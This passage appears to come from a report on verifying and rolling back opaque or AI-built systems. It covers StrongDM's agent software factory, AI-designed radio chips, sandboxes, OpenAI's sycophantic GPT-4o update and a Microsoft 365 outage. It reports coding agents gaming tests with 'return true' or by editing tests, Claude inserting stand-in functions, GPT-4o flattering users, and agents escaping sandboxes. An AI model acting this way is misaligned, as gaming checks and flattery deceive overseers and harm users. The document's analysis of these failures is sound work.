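A direct comparison would probably have caught some of the 19 regressions. In one of them, Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, which the Zig version had read without error. Files of random length would soon have exposed the difference. This method would also have missed the limit on filenames, unless someone had supplied a large enough project. The comparison also produces false alarms. For each of the 128 fixed bugs, the versions differ because the old one is wrong, so a person has to decide which result is right.

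A user whose program breaks on version 1.4 can also go back to the old version, 1.3.14, and because Bun stores little of its users' data, there is not much else to restore. This option becomes less useful over time. Version 1.3.14 is the last that Bun's developers wrote in Zig, so anyone who returns to it gives up later fixes. A program that uses a later feature, such as the HTTP/2 support added to Bun's web server in 1.4.1, won't run on 1.3.14 without changes. A fork called Buz still builds the program with Zig, but it has no connection to Bun's developers.

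In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three things a team needs to repeat the rewrite: an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, so he could see that something was wrong when Claude put in stand-ins for real functions. A team that never understood its program would be less likely to notice such problems, even with the same tests.

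A new program has no old version to compare it with, so the method loses its best evidence. A team can still try its instructions on a small part, have separate AI instances look for mistakes, and run the program in a sandbox. Fuzzing and canary releases can still reveal crashes, because a crash is recognizable without an older version. But if the program miscalculates a tax bill without crashing, these checks will probably miss the error. Asking the AI system to write the tests as well may not help, because it can misread the task in the same way both times. Without an old version to restore, rollback means switching the program off, which is a good option only while people can still do the work without it.

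Sometimes an existing program can serve as the oracle for a new one, meaning the source of correct results to test against. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and Bun's developers run part of the Node.js test suite on every change. jarred and colleagues report that version 1.4 added 1,517 of these tests. An AI-written payroll program could similarly run alongside the existing one for a few months while someone compares the payslips. Where no program has done the job before, people first have to write down what counts as a correct result, and the tests can be no better than that description.

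## StrongDM's software factory and AI-designed radio chips

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach which servers and databases. In February 2026 it announced that people on its AI team must not write or review code. They describe what a user should be able to do, and AI systems write a program and test it against those descriptions. Engineers at Princeton University have used deep learning to design radio chips whose layouts they cannot interpret. A few curves can describe how such a chip must behave, so a laboratory can check the chip far more thoroughly than StrongDM can check its program.

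### Scenarios kept from the coding agents

StrongDM's technology chief, McCarthy (2026), writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the three-person team started in July 2025 and got little done until it added tests. The coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, then looked for shortcuts. One was `return true`, which reports success whatever the input and so passes any test that only checks for success. Agents that can edit the code can often also edit its tests.

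The team therefore began writing scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish. For example, a new salesperson might get access to the customer database and lose it on leaving the company. The team often stores the scenarios outside the code, where the agents cannot fit the program to them. McCarthy compares this to the data that researchers hold back from training to test a model on something new. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, likens it to hiring an outside team of testers.

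Hidden scenarios become less reliable as tests with repeated use. If the agents learn after each attempt which scenarios failed, and try again often enough, the program will come to fit those scenarios even though the agents never read them. A team can guard against this by keeping some scenarios for a single final run.

Some of StrongDM's programs contain AI models and can behave differently each time they run, so one successful run proves little. The team runs the scenarios many times and calculates

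satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

An AI model often decides which runs count as satisfactory. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this is circular, because the judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Some evidence supports this objection. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Rodrigo Caridad of Greptile had two AI coding tools review 500 changes by each tool, and both found more of the severe bugs in the other's code than in their own, so a judge from a different developer would probably help.

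Satisfaction is an average, so it can hide a serious failure even if the judge is good. Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each, and the only failure is one scenario in which a dismissed employee always keeps access to the payroll database. Satisfaction is then 99.9%, the same as if the failure were a badly formatted message. Judging from the user's point of view can also miss some failures of security software, since an employee who gets too much access has no reason to complain. Somebody has to write scenarios from the point of view of the security department or an attacker.

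### Copies of Slack and Okta

StrongDM's program manages permissions across services that other companies run, so testing it requires services to connect to. Thousands of test runs an hour on the real ones would exceed their request limits, set off their abuse detection and cost money, so the team had its agents build imitations of six services: Okta, which manages logins; the task tracker Jira; the messaging service Slack; and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets.

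The copies imitate only how a service responds from outside. According to Willison, the team gave the agents the public documentation for a service's programming interface and had them write a program that behaves accordingly. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, set the stricter goal that a popular service's client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to communicate with it, should work with the copy exactly as they do with the original. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

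Under the 3/p rule for canary releases, if 3,000 requests get the same response from the copy and the original, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind would get a different one. The result doesn't cover other kinds of request. The client libraries are valuable because StrongDM's agents did not write them. An agent that misreads Okta's documentation may make the same mistake in the product and in the copy. The product will then work with the copy but fail with the real Okta.

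Running client libraries against the copies mainly tests whether responses have the right form. It is less likely to reveal how slowly Slack answers under heavy load, or how long a withdrawn permission keeps working in other services. The copies also have no request limits. This lets the team run many tests, but a program that sends too many requests will work on a copy and fail on the real service. The real services also change, so an accurate copy may become wrong within months.

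A copy of a service such as Okta is in some respects better for testing than the live service, which Okta couldn't reasonably be expected to break for a test. A tester can make the copy fail halfway through withdrawing a permission, see what the program does, and replay the same sequence after a fix.

### What results StrongDM has shown

McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction scores, defect rates or comparison with human-reviewed code. A post on StrongDM's blog claims that the system corrects itself without people, but also gives no figures.

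Willison visited the team in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests. He saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the copied services and a swarm of simulated users. The demonstrations are good evidence that the system was running after three months, but they don't show how often its programs are wrong. He found it notable that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code, and asked how to prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. He considers the hidden scenarios and the copied services interesting steps toward an answer.

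Willison also questions the cost. McCarthy says a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement. That is about $20,000 a month per engineer. Willison doubts that many products could earn enough to pay for it, especially if a competitor's agents can copy a new feature within hours.

Outsiders can inspect some of the code because StrongDM has published CXDB, a 32,200-line program that stores the agents' conversations and results. In *Building Attractor*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader spent a few minutes on the code and found several likely bugs, without being sure of any. The program silently ignored some errors and determined how to handle others by searching the text of its own error messages. Someone apparently from StrongDM replied that the company had decided only days earlier to publish the code and would set agents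 to work on the problems, and conceded that human experts can still beat the models in general.

Ignored errors are a particular problem for code that nobody reads, because a canary release can only compare errors that the program reports.

PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* finds only a handful of companies that have publicly described working without any human reading the code. PostHog, which sells tools for software teams, says that agents write about 70% of its code changes and that people skim at least 80% of those. The article also reports an argument by Dex Horthy, head of HumanLayer, that such factories will fail because training rewards models for passing tests and doesn't penalize code that is hard to change later. Scenarios would not reveal this problem early, since they measure only what the program does now.

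Stanford Law School raises the related worry that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Rollback would still be possible, but McCarthy's account stops before release and mentions neither rollback nor canary releases, so it is unclear what would limit the damage if a flaw got past the scenarios. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced in March that the security company Delinea had bought StrongDM, but the acquisition is little evidence for or against the factory.

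### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. They contain metal structures that guide, split and combine the signals, as well as transistors. A 60 GHz radio wave has a wavelength of only 5 mm in air and less inside a chip, so the exact shape of the metal matters. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust it through repeated simulations.

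Karahan, Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, start from the required performance and search for a layout that delivers it. The layout can be a grid of small squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of 20 by 20 squares has 2^400 possible layouts, about 2.6 × 10^120, and simulating even a million of them would be slow. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict a layout's scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others, at every frequency. As *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains, an evolutionary algorithm then generates and tests variations, and the whole search takes minutes.

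The best layouts have no obvious structure. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, compared one to a QR code, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. ZME Science quotes him as saying, "Humans cannot understand them, but they can work better." He also warned that the method produces some faulty layouts, so people still have to oversee it, Electronics For You reports. The neural network only approximates the physics, and a search through so many layouts may well find some that look good only because of the network's errors. A full electromagnetic simulation can expose many of these before anyone makes the chip.

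One of the group's fabricated amplifiers works from 30 to 94 GHz and can handle several bands at once at billions of bits per second, according to the title of a paper that *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites. To measure a chip like this, engineers put fine probes on its contacts, feed in a signal of known frequency and power, and record the output. They raise the input until the output stops growing, note this maximum, and repeat the test at other frequencies. Between 30 and 94 GHz, the maximum stays above half its peak value, a drop of 3 decibels.

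Sengupta's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's summary of an article he wrote in 2026. Electronics For You reports more cautiously that they matched engineers' designs and in some cases outperformed them. Both reports rely on the designers' accounts. Another laboratory with the same chip could repeat the measurements, but nobody outside StrongDM can recalculate its satisfaction score.

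The Princeton group has since moved from single structures to whole amplifiers. In 2025 it presented power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz at the main chip design conference. At the 2026 conference it presented low-noise amplifiers, which boost the faint signals a receiver picks up. The design method for these lets engineers set the style anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". If the classical versions perform nearly as well, engineers could avoid some of the opacity by choosing a layout they understand.

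Other groups have taken up similar methods. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that work on power amplifiers by Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, won the best paper award at a 2025 symposium on radio-frequency chips. *TACS-RF* (2026) gives AI agents engineers' design tools to assemble radio circuits.

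### Why measurement is stronger for an amplifier

The metal structures in these chips are linear, meaning that if two signals enter together, the output is the sum of what each would have produced alone. Any signal can be broken down into pure frequencies, so a structure's responses to those frequencies determine its response to every signal. Measuring a two-connection structure from 30 to 94 GHz in steps of 0.1 GHz gives four scattering parameters at each of 641 frequencies, or 2,564 values. Those values almost completely describe what the structure does in that band.

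The gaps between the measured frequencies are fairly safe because the response changes smoothly with frequency. Metal structures on a chip lose energy quickly, which keeps their resonances broad. A resonance at 60 GHz with a quality factor of 30 (the frequency divided by the width of the resonance) is 2 GHz wide and covers about 20 measured points. Software has no such smoothness, so more tests with a wildcard in the 21st field would not have suggested that a specific value there would crash CrowdStrike's sensor.

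Transistors make the complete amplifier harder to test than its metal structures. Their output isn't proportional to the input when the signal is strong, so engineers also have to vary the power, supply voltage and temperature. An amplifier that works correctly between 30 and 94 GHz can still oscillate at 5 GHz, or when connected to an antenna that reflects more of the signal than the test equipment did. Engineers know these problems from ordinary amplifiers and can test for them without understanding the layout. They also need to measure several chips, since no two are exactly alike.

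The radio chips also have a better test oracle than StrongDM's software, because a measuring instrument has no part in the design and does not share the neural network's mistakes. Some instruments can measure inside the structure. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026), for example, uses light to measure the electric field of a filter designed by deep learning. In StrongDM's factory, by contrast, AI models write the program, build the copied services and often judge the result.

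A range of 64 GHz is wide for an amplifier, but the chip's overall task is very narrow, and buyers can keep it within the tested frequencies, temperatures and voltages. Nobody can write a similar data sheet for a program that manages permissions, because its behavior depends on every earlier change and on whatever Slack and Okta send back. Programmers can still get part of the chip's advantage by narrowing a component's task. For example, a function that takes one 16-bit number and stores nothing between calls has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can verify it by trying them all if the right answers are known.

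### What a sandbox restricts

The copied services keep StrongDM's tests away from real accounts only if the program cannot also contact the real services. A sandbox is meant to prevent that contact. It can restrict four things, but each restriction leaves a gap that depends on what the program needs to do its work.

| Restriction | How it works | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The program sees one folder or a disposable copy of the disk | Anything sensitive that somebody left in that folder |
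| Network | The system blocks all connections or allows a short list of addresses | Data sent through an allowed address |
| Credentials | The program gets a test account or a key with few rights that soon expires | Misuse of whatever the key permits |
| Spending | The system caps processor time, memory and payments | Any loss below the cap |

Lampson described the original problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure the program won't pass it on. Lampson showed that the program could leak the data in many ways, such as saving it in a file for its owner or hiding it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program could read the data from the changing load. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent many of these leaks,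 but Lampson thought this impractical because useful programs depend on others.

Modern sandboxes close more of these channels, but AI agents under test reached real systems in 2026, so people need to check that a sandbox contains what runs inside it.

Even a sandbox without leaks cannot reveal behavior that depends on something missing from its copy of the world. If the copy of Okta withdraws permissions instantly and the real one takes a minute, no sandbox test will show what a dismissed employee can do in that minute. More runs do not help, because every run has the same omission. Biologists face a similar limit when they grow an engineered organism in a closed greenhouse.

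A sandbox also cannot prevent harm from using the program's answer. Lampson's customer wanted the program to return a result but send nothing to anyone else, so confinement deliberately lets the answer out. If a sandboxed program recommends bad firewall settings and an administrator applies them to the real firewall, the company is exposed even though the program had no access to files or the network. Similarly, a faulty amplifier layout that does no harm in a simulator may be dangerous in a car's radar.

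Engineers can measure the amplifier's performance before anyone relies on the design. When nobody can check an AI's answer, the precautions have to apply to the people who act on it. For example, the administrator could try the new settings on one small office first and keep the old ones ready to restore.

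## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of the model behind ChatGPT on a small number of users, who liked it, and then released it to everyone. Four days after the rollout began, the company started withdrawing the new version because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. The trial had worked as designed, but it measured users' approval, which the sycophancy increased.

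GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode. A trained model is even harder to read than a million lines of unfamiliar code, because it is a huge collection of numbers adjusted by training, none of which is an instruction to flatter. So OpenAI finds out how a new version behaves mainly by trying it.

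### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trains an update. The model writes answers to prompts, and training uses several reward signals to score the answers and make high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior.

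The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores higher when

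0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

which is true for any w above 0.4. If one change raises w from 0.2 to 0.35, honest answers still win. A second change of the same size raises it to 0.5, and flattery wins. Tests of either change alone would find nothing wrong, so only a test of the combined model can reveal the problem, and that test has to measure flattery.

### From the A/B test to the rollback

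*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which resembles a canary release but can compare several new versions at once. A version that employees came to call HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

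The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before any user sees it, generally looked good too. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly focused on harm by malicious users.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said after talking with the model that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few people's impressions. It went with the metrics and later called this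 the wrong decision.

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and should finish for paying users later that day, as Fortune reported.

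The rollback removed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When a team cannot separate a model's good changes from its bad ones, it can only keep or roll back both.

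### Why the trial gave the wrong answer

A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that the flattering version was better. The statistical limits of canary releases, such as too few requests to reveal a rare fault, therefore do not explain this failure. Suppose users approve of 60% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones. With 1,000 ratings in each group, the difference is 4.7 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. With 10,000 in each group, it is about 15.

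The A/B test may even have selected for flattery, since the most flattering of several otherwise equal candidates will tend to win. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so the trial could not reveal that the ratings were misleading. Users exposed the flaw by describing it in their own words, and aggregate ratings don't include such descriptions.

A trial can miss a harm because nobody measures it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A team can close a gap like this by adding a metric, but only if someone thinks to measure that harm.

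Harmful answers can also look like an improvement when success is measured by return visits. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who talked with sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less likely to say they should apologize, but also more likely to say they would use the AI again. The person who is owed an apology does not get to rate the answer. More metrics of satisfaction or usage would not help, because somebody other than the user has to judge whether the answers are good.

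Finally, harm may come only after the trial has ended. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already struggling may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show the effect of the April update, which most users had for only a few days, and nobody knows how many would have occurred with a less flattering model. But some of the episodes lasted weeks or months, far longer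 than a company would normally want to delay an update.

### Changes to the release process

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch and comment on them, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. These measures give testers' impressions a formal role, which they lacked in April. Volunteers' comments may expose flaws that ratings hide, though people who volunteer to test a chatbot may differ from those it is most likely to harm.

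GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is the best evidence that OpenAI can reduce a flaw once it measures it. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a model trained to get a low score may still flatter users in ways that the scoring method misses.

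Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University also tested GPT-5 and found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

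The incentive to please users remained. After complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer. The announcement said internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, according to a user who quotes it in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI had no such test to consult in April. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Users' daily return was one of the metrics on which HH had done best.

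Later models also picked up a habit that nobody had thought to test for and that no evaluation revealed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used more and more metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored such metaphors, and that a feedback loop in training spread them to other modes. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as everything else. The habit was mostly harmless, but much like the flattery, it arose from a small incentive with an unintended effect, and it grew across several generations of models before OpenAI traced the cause.

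OpenAI now also has AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened, and examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. OpenAI deliberately does not train models to improve users' mood. The search can find problems that nobody anticipated, but it is poorly suited to detecting flattery, which tends to leave people in a better mood.

### The cost of withdrawing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that Altman promised the next day to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to statements Willison (2025) collected. OpenAI could remove the model and restore it within days, so the obstacle to withdrawing it was user opposition rather than a technical limit.

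In April, users had been using HH for only a few days, and many wanted it gone. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that by August, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest over its removal. About 13% expressed dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it so suddenly a huge blow.

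A better model may not replace what such users have lost. They have learned which prompts work and what kind of answer to expect, and a new model makes part of that knowledge useless. Wu studied 61,846 protest posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that no other model was an adequate substitute. Both studies cover only people who used the protest's hashtag, so they show why some users objected but not how many did.

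The flaw probably strengthened users' reliance. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima attributes both GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to form emotional connections with users, often by mirroring and encouraging them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Unlike a program that crashes, a flattering model can make users defend the version that harms some of them instead of wanting the old one back.

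Their objections may still be justified. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, while families were suing OpenAI over other users' deaths. OpenAI had to weigh the harm of keeping the model against the harm of removing it, without a good measure of either. The damage formula leaves out the harm of withdrawing a release, which grows as people come to rely on it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 190 days after its first attempt. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users could choose the model and they had to select it again for every new chat. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Journal. People briefed on the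 decision told the newspaper that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

Protest peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In August, users had lost the old model almost overnight. This time they had six months to try the alternatives while it was still available, although the final notice was only 15 days. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to demand rights for users (27.7% compared with 14.9%). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people accept a withdrawal more readily if they can choose when to switch. A company can therefore withdraw a release in stages, much as it introduces one, though a slow withdrawal leaves people exposed to the flaw for longer.

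After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's on 17 February, but Wu notes that an unchanging version from November 2024 remained available. Some users had already started building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published three days before the retirement.

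## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. The cause was a defect in a change that Microsoft had begun to release in July. It had rolled the change out in stages over several weeks, then run it worldwide for more than three months without visible harm. Unlike OpenAI, whose trial of GPT-4o failed because nobody measured flattery, Microsoft was certainly measuring whether its servers responded. They kept responding until several ordinary conditions coincided and put them under a load that the new code could not handle.

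About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, which includes Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain the health service canceled some operations, and some of its staff went back to paper records. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, though any estimate depends heavily on how much of the lost work people caught up on later.

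### From the July change to the outage

The defect was in the gateway servers, which pass connections from programs such as Outlook to the services behind them. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) describes it as a latent Windows defect that exists only in a configuration used by Exchange Online, not in standard Windows. The July change was itself a repair that Microsoft had written specifically for these servers, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

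Microsoft 365 has two independent gateway systems, built differently, and many services can switch from one to the other when something goes wrong, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains. Early on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made connections to Teams, the chat and meetings program, time out, so Teams switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports. It was evening in North America, and the gateway largely handled the extra traffic for about 15 hours.

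The times in the table come from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which both summarize the final report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers establish that servers are missing and traffic has not surged |
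| 13 November, 07:20 | A repair reverses the July change on part of the gateway |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The outage ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service when North American traffic reached its daily peak. Servers began to lock up, and the traffic management system sent their users to other servers, which then locked up too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. Another fault caused this separation to fail, but Charles Lamanna, the executive who publicly explained the outage, did not describe it.

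Before the outage, isolated servers had begun to fail in some regions after Teams switched gateways, according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. But engineers received the high-priority alert about Exchange Online only at about 16:20, when the outage began. A few failed servers don't look alarming in a system where servers often fail. According to IBTimes UK, an internal memo quotes Lamanna as saying the component had been through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. Google's canary system carries a similar risk, since it ignores failures that were common in past releases.

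### Why the load tests passed

A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data. Programs need locks because two tasks that change the same data at once can corrupt it. When many tasks need the same lock, they wait, which programmers call lock contention. Waiting tasks take up memory, and they also take up processor time if they keep checking whether the lock is free. On Microsoft's servers, contention in a Windows process that handles incoming connections used up both memory and processor time.

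An invented example shows why a more powerful machine can suffer more. Suppose each request needs 1 millisecond of ordinary work, which every core of the processor can do independently, and then holds the lock for 0.05 milliseconds. The lock can then let through at most 1/0.05 = 20 requests per millisecond, however many cores the server has. Without waiting, the cores could process

8 cores: 8/1.05 = 7.6 requests per millisecond

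32 cores: 32/1.05 = 30.5 requests per millisecond

If a tester runs the 8-core machine at full speed, the lock is in use only 38% of the time and nothing seems wrong. On the 32-core machine, requests arrive at the lock faster than it can handle them, and about 11 cores are waiting at any moment. In practice, a lock can also slow down as more cores compete for it, so that the larger machine gets less done than it did under a lighter load.

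*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that the test traffic differed from real traffic. Lock contention can make a program that runs well on weak machines run worse on strong ones. Testing on weak machines is usually the cautious choice because, without this problem, the program should run even better on strong ones.

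The staged rollout missed the defect for a different reason. Expanding from 1% of the servers to all of them tested the new code on more machines, in more regions and for longer, but presumably not under a heavier load, because each server still received its normal share of traffic. The 3/p rule for canary releases doesn't help with this defect, because it almost never caused a failure below a certain load and made almost every server fail above it.

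### A cascade among 100 servers

Suppose 100 servers share 8,000 requests. A server can normally handle 150 at once, but one with the defect locks up if it gets more than 95.

| Situation | Requests | Working servers | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 8,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 5% more traffic | 8,400 | 100 | 84 |
| 14 servers out of service | 8,000 | 86 | 93 |
| Both at once | 8,400 | 86 | 98 |
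| After 66 more servers lock up | 8,400 | 20 | 420 |

The system can handle the missing servers or the extra traffic, but not both. Traffic is never spread perfectly evenly, so one server locks up before the others. The remaining 85 then get 99 requests each, and after ten more fail, the other 75 get 112 each. Redirecting users protects them when a single server breaks, but here every redirected user makes the next failure more likely.

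Servers without the defect would have handled 98 requests easily. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the three conditions, even combined, were within the normal operating range.

The gateway in the example needs 89 servers to handle 8,400 requests and has 86. If it turned away 230 requests, less than 3% of the total, each server would handle 95 and none would lock up. Once only 20 servers are working, it has to turn away 6,500 requests, or 77%. Refusing some requests to save the rest is called load shedding, and the gateway can refuse far fewer if it starts before the cascade.

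Barriers between groups of servers could also have limited the damage. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) explains that traffic went to healthy servers worldwide, which spread the problem. With working barriers, the cascade might have stopped in North America, since it was night in much of Asia and servers there should have had spare capacity.

But barriers also prevent groups from sharing load. Suppose Microsoft splits the 100 servers into ten groups, each with 840 requests, and two servers in one group are out of service. The other eight have to handle 105 requests each and lock up. Without barriers, the 98 working servers would have handled about 86 each. Smaller groups therefore fail more often, but each failure affects fewer people. Microsoft has chosen this trade-off and plans to make its failure zones smaller.

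### How the preliminary and final reports differ

Microsoft's explanation changed as it learned more. In an early post, it attributed the outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade and a recent network change. The preliminary report of 15 November instead described the July defect, the switch by Teams and the missing 14% of capacity. The final report confirmed the defect but corrected or added several details.

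The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but Microsoft's final report corrects this to planned maintenance. According to IBTimes UK, the servers were out of service because Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service. A routine rollout therefore helped to expose a defect introduced by an earlier one. A server cannot handle traffic while it is being updated, so each stage of a rollout reduces the spare capacity that protects the system.

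The final report also identifies the routing problem that made Teams switch and lists peak traffic in North America as a separate condition. Lamanna, summarizing the preliminary findings, said that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding at the worst moment, apparently across the whole gateway, but El Cronista's summary of the final report applies that figure to servers in North America. If El Cronista is right, fewer servers elsewhere stopped responding than Lamanna's account suggested.

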